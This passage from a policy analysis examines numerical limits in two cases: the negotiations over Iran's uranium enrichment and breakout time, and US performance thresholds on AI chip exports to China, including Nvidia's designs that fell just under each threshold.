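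Iran resumed enrichment in early 2006. That year, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and, when Iran refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions.

Zero enrichment was as clear as a limit could be, because a single running centrifuge would break it. Iran broke it openly, going from 164 centrifuges in its first test group to about 19,000 installed by 2013. By then it had also begun enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent for a research reactor in Tehran. The limit's clarity did not make it any easier for Iran to accept. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment, and Iran's leaders treated enrichment as a national right worth major sacrifices.

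In November 2013 the United States and five other powers signed an interim agreement with Iran, in which they accepted that a final deal would include some enrichment in Iran. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent in the meantime. From then on the negotiators argued about how much enrichment Iran could keep.

### "No weapon" or "no weapons capability"

While diplomats backed away from demanding zero enrichment, politicians argued about what would justify an attack. Obama said in 2012 that he would not accept Iran having a nuclear weapon. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and many members of Congress wanted to stop Iran earlier, before it had the capability to build one.

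Hymans and Gratias (2013), in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, trace the disagreement over where to draw the line to two guesses about Iran's behaviour. If Iran meant to build untested bombs in secret, as Israel had, the line should be drawn at its stock of weapons material, the last thing outsiders could track reliably. If Iran would test a bomb before relying on it, the line could be drawn later, at signs of a test, which American intelligence would almost certainly see. Hymans and Gratias expected a test, because a country that wants to deter its enemies needs them to believe in its weapons, and Iran had consistently tested its missiles before putting them into service. But Robert Gates, a former American defence secretary, did not know how anyone could verify that a country on the threshold had not assembled a bomb.

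Netanyahu defined "capability" as a quantity of enriched uranium. In September 2012 he drew a red line across a cartoon bomb at the United Nations, and Israeli officials explained that it stood for 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, which would have put Iran one or two months from a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium. Iran stayed below that limit, partly by turning some of the material into an oxide powder for reactor fuel, but it still moved closer to a bomb by adding centrifuges and uranium enriched to lower levels.

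*Our Iran Policy Has Failed*, published by JINSA, an American group that promotes security ties with Israel, describes this as working around the line. Ten years later Iran had produced several times the forbidden amount, and Israeli officials were warning it not to enrich uranium above 60 percent. This supports Lebovic's view that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on finding the right red line.

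### The numbers of 2015

The final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, replaced that argument with a set of limits that applied together. The main ones were these:

| Subject | Limit under the deal | Iran's position before |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent, for 15 years | Nearly 20 percent, until the interim agreement |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kilograms of uranium gas, containing about 203 kilograms of uranium, for 15 years | About 10,000 kilograms of gas |
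| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, for 10 years | About 19,000 installed, roughly half of them running |
| Heavy water | About 130 tonnes, later 90 | No agreed limit |

Heavy water matters because reactors that use it are good at producing plutonium. The deal also had some yes-or-no terms on plutonium. Iran removed the core of an unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete, and it promised that for 15 years it would not reprocess spent fuel.

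American negotiators chose the uranium limits to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. They needed a single measure of the limits' combined effect because a country can make up for less uranium or fewer centrifuges with more of the other. A country with a larger stock of uranium needs fewer centrifuges, and one with better centrifuges can start from a smaller stock.

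A rough calculation combines the limits to estimate how long Iran would need to make 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Starting from natural uranium, the job takes about 4,800 units if the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste. Each of Iran's old centrifuges supplies about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them would supply about 4,550 units a year and finish in nearly 13 months.

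Iran could have saved time by starting with its permitted stock of enriched uranium, but that stock contained only 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, a third of the amount needed for one bomb. Using it would have cut the enrichment time by about a fifth, to roughly ten months, not counting the time needed to reconnect the centrifuges for high enrichment. With about 1,100 kilograms of the same enriched uranium gas, Iran could have skipped natural uranium and finished in about three and a half months with those centrifuges.

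A small breach looked harmless because, by the same arithmetic, exceeding the stock limit by 1 percent would have shortened breakout time by less than a day.

### A tenth of a tonne of heavy water

Inspectors had unusually good access. They could visit the enrichment plants daily, instruments measured enrichment levels continuously, and cameras and seals covered the stored centrifuges. The IAEA also monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts and the supply of uranium from the mines, so a secret plant would have needed its own hidden supply chain. A dispute over access to a suspicious undeclared site could last up to 24 days. Inspectors were therefore almost certain to detect a breach of the numerical limits at known plants, but less certain to detect hidden work.

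In February 2016, a month after the deal took effect, inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes of heavy water. Iran shipped 20 tonnes abroad a week later. The United States then bought 32 tonnes of Iranian heavy water for about $8.6 million, which critics saw as paying Iran to overproduce. In November inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, expressed concern, and Iran sent 11 tonnes to Oman. Nobody imposed a penalty for either overrun.

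The overruns came to 0.7 percent and less than 0.1 percent, and Iran had no working reactor in which to use the material to make plutonium. The limit was also loosely worded. It was defined as Iran's "needs", estimated at 130 tonnes, so Iranian officials could argue that the figure was not a strict ceiling. Restoring international sanctions over a tenth of a tonne would have been absurd, but the governments did not have to choose between that and doing nothing, because inspectors saw the excess quickly and Iran could ship it out.

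Some critics feared that small exceptions would lead to larger ones. The Institute for Science and International Security reported in 2016 that the commission overseeing the deal had exempted some low-enriched uranium in waste and other hard-to-recover forms from the stock limit. If the critics were right, Iran should have begun to push the limits on enrichment level or the number of centrifuges. It had not done so by May 2018, when the United States withdrew. But 28 months is a short test, and Iran was earning more from oil every month that it complied.

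### Leaving the deal in steps

President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal because he considered it too weak and too temporary, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying. The United States restored its sanctions in 2018 and ended the last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil in May 2019.

The United States had now imposed its main penalty on Iran even though Iran was complying, which took away much of Iran's reason to keep complying. Some reason remained, because the other parties stayed in the deal and the Security Council's sanctions were still lifted. Iran had respected the same numerical limits while it was getting something in return, which is evidence against blaming its later breaches on the limits being numerical.

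In May 2019, Iran announced that it would reduce its compliance every 60 days unless the Europeans found a way to restore its oil and banking income. It took these steps openly and pointed out that they were reversible. Iran was using small violations to bargain, so it had no reason to hide them.

| Date | Iran's step | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the stock limit by about 1 percent, then enriched to 4.5 percent | European protests, but no formal dispute |
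| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | The United States ended a sanctions waiver for foreign work at the site |
| January 2020 | Dropped the limit on centrifuges | Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure, then extended it without a deadline |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20 percent | Protests; talks on restoring the deal began in April |
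| February 2021 | Reduced inspectors' access | The Europeans prepared a censure at the IAEA, then dropped it |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60 percent, days after sabotage at Natanz | Protests; the talks continued |

The first row is the clearest example in this case of a threat failing against a small violation. Inspectors confirmed the overrun on the day it happened. Two weeks later the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, said that none of the remaining parties considered the breaches significant enough to start the dispute procedure. The governments saw the breach and let it pass because it was small, though they also knew that Iran was reacting to American sanctions.

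Washington had been moving towards a stricter line of its own, that any reduction in the one-year breakout time was unacceptable. Brewer and Nephew described this shift in *The new red line on Iran will fail* in 2019, when the administration had barely begun to announce it. The Arms Control Association's *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* called it the administration's first real red line for the nuclear programme. It was a poor choice of red line, because Iran's first breach of the stock limit shortened breakout time by only hours, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate. The United States added sanctions that summer but did not use force over the breach.

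The response to Iran's later steps was mild even though enriching to 60 percent far exceeded the 3.67 percent limit. By then the Europeans and the new Biden administration hoped to restore the deal and thought a harsh penalty would end that chance. According to Brewer and Rome (2023), Iran balked at a restored agreement in March 2022 and again that September, after which President Joe Biden called the deal dead.

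Small punishments did not work well either. When the IAEA's board censured Iran in June 2022 over uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 cameras. After another censure in November, it began enriching to 60 percent at Fordow as well. With American sanctions already in place, a censure did Iran little harm, and Iran could respond with a step that worried the other side more.

The accumulation also made the remaining limits harder to check in time. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days. IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify highly enriched material like Iran's every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), so Iran could have completed a breakout between two visits. In NTI's *Eric Brewer on the Iranian Nuclear Program’s Entry Into Dangerous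 New Territory*, Brewer therefore urged governments to press Iran for daily visits to its enrichment sites.

### A line at 90 percent

Once Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, the next obvious limit was 90 percent. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay of December 2021, Brewer and Miller urged Biden to commit to using force against Iran's nuclear facilities if it began enriching to that level. They reasoned that Iran could not reconcile such enrichment with a peaceful programme, according to *Of Carrots and Sticks* (2021), a response published on a trade-law blog. The reply favoured lasting economic relief over military threats.

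The proposal did fairly well against the four weaknesses that Miller had described with Altman. Ninety percent is precise, and inspectors could detect enrichment to that level at a plant they visited often enough. It was less arbitrary than Reagan's 5 percent limit for Pakistan, since people everywhere recognise 90 percent as the usual level for weapons.

The line was weak because it left Iran free to collect as much 60 percent uranium as it liked. By the same method as before, enriching enough of this material for one bomb to 90 percent takes about 60 separative work units, little more than a hundredth of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. The line stood out politically, but Iran would reach it only after nearly all the technical effort was done. A lower line was hardly possible in 2021, because Iran had already passed 5, 20 and 60 percent without the military response that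 such a line would have required.

France, Germany and Britain adopted a version of it in 2023. Foreign Affairs (2024) reports that they threatened to restore the Security Council's sanctions if Iran enriched uranium to weapons grade or sent missiles to Russia. Iran responded by threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would probably have ended international monitoring.

Early that year inspectors had found particles enriched to 83.7 percent at Fordow. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation, and the IAEA found no stock of such material. As far as inspectors could tell, Iran never produced uranium enriched to 90 percent in quantity. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough, by the IAEA's measure, for ten weapons if enriched further. In a 2024 interview that Levite and Dalton quote, Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic agency,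 compared the programme to a car whose parts had all been made.

Iran may have stayed below 90 percent enrichment because of the threats, or because stopping at 60 percent gave it most of what it wanted. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer 2026) points out that staying just short of a bomb can deter enemies who fear that an attack would push the country to build one, but can also invite a preventive attack. Israel attacked in June 2025 without waiting for Iran to reach 90 percent. A government that sees this has less reason to believe that staying below the next limit will protect it.

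### Snapback

The 2015 deal's heaviest penalty was "snapback", a procedure for restoring the Security Council's old sanctions. Any party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran had committed a "significant" breach. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, all the earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force.

Snapback reversed the usual effect of a veto. Russia or China could normally block new sanctions against Iran, but snapback had the Council vote on whether to keep sanctions relief, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Any one of those three could therefore restore the sanctions. This kept reluctant allies on the Council from blocking the penalty, but the penalty could not be adjusted in size.

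The parties had milder options. The deal allowed a country with a complaint to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part", so the European Union could have restored a few of its sanctions. But Iran had declared that it would treat even a partial return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Even a small penalty therefore risked leading Iran to abandon limits that mattered far more than the original breach.

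The UN penalty was useless against a 1 percent overrun, because no European government was going to end the whole agreement over two extra kilograms of low-enriched uranium. A schedule agreed in advance that brought back one category of sanctions after a lasting breach of a certain size would have been more credible, but it would also have given Russia, China and Iran more details to contest.

The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but almost all the other Council members rejected the attempt because Washington had left the deal. The three European governments did not use snapback for another five years. By the summer of 2025 Iran's breaches were very large, and the right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October. The three governments offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington.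 They triggered snapback on 28 August. In September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

The deadline had made the threat more credible, because the Europeans would lose the option if they waited. Snapback had been too severe for the small breaches of 2019, but by the time the Europeans used it, Iran had less to lose. American sanctions had been restricting Iran's oil trade and banking for seven years, and China, which bought most of the oil Iran still exported, did not accept that the UN sanctions were back. Iran responded to snapback by abandoning an arrangement for renewed inspections that it had reached with the IAEA in Cairo a few weeks earlier.

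### From counting to bombing

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in "non-compliance" for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant near Isfahan that day, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. On 22 June American aircraft struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

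The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants, so estimates of breakout time based on working centrifuges became much longer. The strikes also ended the inspections those estimates relied on, because Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Before the war, the agency could give Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent to a tenth of a kilogram. By February 2026, it could not confirm the stock's size, composition or location.

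The dispute had meanwhile returned to where it stood in 2005. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that talks in the spring of 2025 and in February 2026 stalled over Iran's enrichment capabilities. Trump was demanding a permanent end to enrichment. A critic in Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine sceptical of American military action, argued that Iran would not give up its main bargaining asset for vague promises, and doubted that even a temporary halt would be worth much.

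The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz largely stopped. A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum that Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June. Iran repeated that it would never acquire or develop nuclear weapons, and agreed to settle what would happen to its enriched uranium, with dilution on site under IAEA supervision as the minimum. In return, the United States promised to end all its sanctions on Iran. The two sides left enrichment to a final deal, due within 60 days.

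*Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Trump now suggested he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban. Iran wanted a shorter suspension. So even zero enrichment had become partly a matter of degree, since the two governments were haggling over how long it would last. They also disagreed about whether the diluted uranium would leave Iran.

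The ceasefire broke down within two weeks of the signing. The 60 days ran out in August without an agreement, and Trump turned to more economic pressure (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran*). On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against and could veto any new measures. Iran said it would accept inspections as part of a wider agreement.

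In November the IAEA reported that it could not confirm that Iran's declared nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but had still not seen the bombed plants. By then the American military was offering up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme. Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume while Trump kept threatening to attack its nuclear sites. Later that month Trump said that any new strikes would hit Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex near Natanz, although the United States had not seen "any real activity there" (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*).

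By early December an American naval blockade was in force and Trump was saying he no longer wanted an agreement, as India TV News' *Trump rules out deal with Iran* reports. Iran's foreign ministry said it would not discuss the nuclear programme until the war and the blockade had ended.

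## US performance limits on AI chips for China

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China AI chips above a stated level of performance, and until recently it nearly always refused one. The limits apply to continuous quantities, but they are precise and easy to check. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI, responded to each limit by designing and legally selling a chip that fell just under it. This shows how a numerical limit can lose force even when nobody breaks it.

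### Three limits and the chips beneath them

Developers train a large model by splitting the arithmetic among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. Training speed depends on how fast each chip calculates and how fast it passes data to the others. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted chips that were fast in both respects in its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

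The first measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16, or 4,992, which was above the limit of 4,800. The second measure was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and its limit was 600 gigabytes per second, according to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

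A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits. A month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made the same change to its newer H100 and sold the result in China as the H800. The H800's processing score was more than three times the processing limit. That August the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s.

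The government closed this gap in October 2023 to catch chips that had escaped the first rule but "were still useful for training advanced AI", as Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau. The new rule dropped the data exchange rate, the National Law Review notes, so a processing score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence. It also limited performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a note by the law firm Wiley, describes how a buyer could otherwise have combined many small, efficient chips to match a restricted one.

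Under the new thresholds, which Mondaq also sets out, a data-centre chip fell into the top band if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lower band began at 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The bureau would refuse licences for the top band by default. For the lower band, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required exporters only to notify the government, which then had 25 days to object. Chips below both bands could be sold freely, so the rule restricted chips by degree.

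Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall just below the middle band, with a score of 2,368. It used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100, about 814 square millimetres, and disabled much of it, which kept the density at 2.9. The rule no longer covered data exchange speed, so Nvidia restored it to the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 had.

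Memory speed matters because a chip running a finished language model must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory as it produces text. Where that reading is the bottleneck, the H20 could be about a fifth faster than the H100, though it had only 15 percent of the H100's processing score. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 and for chips with similar memory or data exchange rates. Reuters later reported that the memory threshold was 1,400 gigabytes per second, and that Nvidia had prepared a chip for China, the RTX 6000D, that reached 1,398.

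| Chip | Limit then in force | The chip's figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022: score of 4,800 together with data exchange of 600 GB/s | 4,992; 600 GB/s | Over |
| H100 | Same | About 15,800; 900 GB/s | Over |
| A800 | Same | 4,992; 400 GB/s | Under |
| H800 | Same | About 15,800; 400 GB/s | Under |
| A800 and H800 | 2023: score of 4,800 | 4,992; about 15,800 | Over |
| H20 | 2023: score of 2,400 with density 1.6, or 1,600 with density 3.2 | 2,368; density 2.9 | Under |
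| H20 | April 2025: memory speed of 1,400 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | Over |
| RTX 6000D | Same | 1,398 GB/s | Under |

The limits failed mainly because they were incomplete. Each restricted only some of the features that make a chip useful, and Nvidia improved the others as much as it could. The arbitrariness of the cutoffs mattered less. A chip scoring 2,368 is hardly different from one scoring 2,400, but a chip just under a low limit is still weak, and the H20 was poor at arithmetic.

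In the nuclear cases, the dependent country edged towards the limit while the United States tried to hold it. With AI chips, an American company pushed against the limit, so China did not have to. The company wanted the sales, and its engineers were better suited to this work than the government's.

The bureau did fix some weaknesses. Companies had complained that the original processing score could be calculated in several ways, and the 2023 rule gave a single definition. It also gave chip factories a proxy, since a factory may not know the score of a chip it makes for someone else. An order from a Chinese company for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory should make the factory suspect that it needs a licence.

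### What Chinese developers did with them

The best-documented model trained on these chips is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to its technical report, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on unrestricted H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat on most of the tests DeepSeek reported.

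Most of that saving came from the design of DeepSeek-V3, which uses only about a twentieth of its parameters for any one token. But the engineers had to work around the H800's slow data exchange. They assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to communication and wrote software that moved data while the other units were calculating. They also sent each token to no more than four servers. The 2022 limit therefore used up some of DeepSeek's computing power and required a lot of engineering, but it did not keep the company from training a strong model.

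The H800s also stayed useful after the government banned their sale. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2 model on H800s and released it in July 2025, 21 months after the new rule. The bureau had defended the sudden start of the 2022 controls by arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Months of legal H800 sales in 2023 had much the same effect.

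The 2023 limit was harder to work around. It takes 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H800, so at the same efficiency DeepSeek would have needed nearly 14,000 H20s to train V3 in the same two months. That was still feasible, since SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected Nvidia to sell China about a million H20s in 2024, equal in arithmetic speed to 150,000 H100s. But a training run a hundred times larger than V3's would have needed about 1.4 million H20s to finish in that time, more than the expected supply for the whole year. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

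A performance limit on each chip doesn't limit how many chips a country buys, and Washington worries about the total. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, which perform about as well as the RTX 6000D, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The companies wanted the cards mainly for running models. Nvidia's production constrained these orders, since it told partners to expect only 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested.

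A chip's location also can't be inferred from its performance. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, because the 2023 rule covered data centres they owned abroad but not those where they were customers.

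### Licences for the H20 and H200

In 2025 the United States began selling exceptions to its own limits. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter when the United States imposed a licence requirement on them. It expected a charge of $5.5 billion for stock and commitments it could no longer use, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could ship H20s again, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales.

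There was little revenue to share. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

In December President Donald Trump offered China a much better chip, the H200, in return for a 25 percent payment. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has faster memory. In January 2026 a new rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's American competitor AMD, has a processing score of about 20,900, just under the limit. This time the government seems to have set the limits to fit chips that already existed.

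The rule also capped quantity, which the earlier limits had not. A company could ship to China no more than half of what it had shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States. If so, the cap was around a million chips, with as much processing power as 6.7 million H20s.

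The way the government collected its 25 percent made the sales harder. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government charges an import tariff when the Taiwanese-made chips pass through the United States for testing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Chinese officials worried this stop in the United States could introduce hidden vulnerabilities into the chips.

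Almost no H200 chips reached China for months. In February Nvidia had a licence to export a small number but had earned no revenue from them (The Straits Times, *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*). In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that Nvidia had sold none to China, because Beijing wanted its companies to invest in domestic suppliers (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs*, 2026). By May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips. The limit was probably per company, given how many H200s later piled up in Hong Kong. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, still described exports as "minimal" (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

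Sales rose after that. Nvidia reported selling China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200 family in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but didn't say how many were H200s. At $27,000 each, the price Reuters had reported for Chinese buyers, that would be about 90,000 chips, and the government's share would be at most $600 million. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong. So China probably had tens of thousands of H200s, plus an unknown number that arrived through intermediaries.

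On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### Denial and coercion

The nuclear cases mostly involved coercion. Seoul, for instance, could keep its reactor loan by giving up the reprocessing plant. The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 were a policy of denial, which withholds something whatever the other side does. The bureau wanted to keep China from using advanced computing to modernise its military. China could not have obtained A100 chips by making promises about military AI or about the size of the models its companies would train.

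A threat works only if it changes the target's calculations, while denial can work without doing so. China had no limit to comply with, so the United States had no breach to detect and did not have to decide whether a small breach deserved punishment. The case can therefore test whether a government can draw and keep a useful line across a continuous quantity, which is one half of the argument about limits of degree. The other half is whether the threat of losing chips would make China restrain its own AI development, which the case can't test because the United States has not demanded that restraint.

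The results are mixed on the half that this case can test. Nvidia got around the first limit within a month, and the government took eleven more months to respond. The second limit made large training runs much more expensive, although the H20 was excellent for running models. The main change after that was the US government's decision to license a chip with nearly seven times the H20's processing score. Officials had chosen the limit, so they could change it when trade talks or revenue seemed more important. Because no break in the scale marked the change, 21,000 was as easy to write into a rule as 2,400.

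The United States also used chips in trade bargaining. In July 2025 Lutnick said that the return of the H20 was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, whose export China had restricted that spring. The United States was using chips to change China's conduct on magnets rather than AI. China was also applying leverage of its own, and may have gained more from the deal. *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticises the use of the controls for bargaining and for raising revenue.

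The mixture of aims makes any future threat harder to believe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that the government reopened H200 sales in January 2026 while Congress was considering stricter limits on renting chips. A 25 percent payment does not reduce any danger the chips pose, and if Washington is willing to sell them, Beijing needs to know what it must do to keep sales going. The 2026 licences did require Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, but that condition applies to companies rather than Beijing, and it is much narrower than those Washington has attached to chip sales in the Gulf.

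### Does denial use up dependence?

The controls may have pushed China towards other suppliers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the restrictions had cut the company's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Huawei gained much of that business. CSIS argues that the controls led China to speed up its efforts to become self-sufficient in chips.

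Concern about this was one reason for the H200 decision. By December 2025 officials in Washington had moved from outright denial towards "managed access", according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. They hoped that selling China an older chip, while still withholding the newest ones, would slow its push for independence from American technology. In summer 2025 Lutnick had said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to that technology.

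China's conduct since then casts doubt on that plan. Beijing held back most of the H200s even though its companies wanted them. Regulators had considered requiring buyers to show that they were also investing in Chinese chips, and CNA reports that regulators wanted companies to favour domestic processors for running models. If the controls had created China's drive for independence, partly lifting them should have weakened it, but there is little sign that it did. Perhaps the controls had already had a lasting effect, since no Chinese official could assume that the next US administration would keep allowing sales. But China had set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and was aiming for self-sufficiency well before 2022, so some of that drive would have existed without the controls.

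Market share is also a poor measure of dependence, because it doesn't show what a buyer could soon replace. Nvidia's share fell largely because Washington and then Beijing blocked its sales. Prices in China's unofficial market suggest replacement is still difficult. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Chinese companies mostly ignored the RTX 6000D when it came out in 2025, but a year later they were ordering millions of similar cards. Chinese chipmakers still struggle to match Nvidia's leading products, partly because separate American restrictions keep them from buying the best manufacturing equipment.

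The controls have probably made China more determined to escape its dependence on foreign chips without yet enabling it to do so. How long the dependence lasts will be determined more by manufacturing equipment than by chips, because Chinese companies that can't make enough good chips will need foreign ones even if their government strongly disapproves. But the government, not the companies that need the chips, would decide whether to accept an American condition. Beijing has shown that it will let its companies go short for the sake of independence, so it is harder to threaten than prices alone would suggest.

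Selling more chips would not straightforwardly restore American leverage, because Washington also fears China having them. The loan it withheld from Seoul was for a power station, and receiving it brought South Korea no closer to a bomb. An H200 sold to keep a Chinese company dependent will also train that company's next model. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, opposes even small sales on such grounds.

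A chip is also hard to use as leverage once it has been sold. Power reactors need new fuel every year or two, so a fuel cutoff eventually shuts them down. Chips keep working for years, as the H800s did, so cutting off sales only slows the growth of the buyer's stock. Rented computing power is more like fuel, because the owner of the data centre can cut it off at once. Renting chips abroad to China's AI companies would have been one of the better ways for a government to gain leverage over them.

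On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to require data centres anywhere in the world to get an American licence before providing large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). It also required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion to China. Beijing condemned the rules and promised countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in a television interview that same week that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. He did not say that China would have to do anything first.

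## Conditions on AI chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United States has asked more of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia than of China. Both Gulf states want to become world centres for AI and need American permission to buy the chips. The United States has used that need to pull their AI companies away from Chinese ones. Of the AI cases, this one is the most similar to the pressure on South Korea and Taiwan. The published conditions cover who owns the companies, who uses the chips and how well the buyers guard them, but none limits how powerful a model the Gulf states may train.

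### Giving up Huawei

The United States first put pressure on G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Earlier American administrations had feared that advanced chips sold to the UAE would leak to China, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. In 2024 G42 got rid of its equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and its stake in ByteDance, TikTok's owner, according to *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, from the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape. Microsoft said the same year that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and it now has a seat on G42's board.

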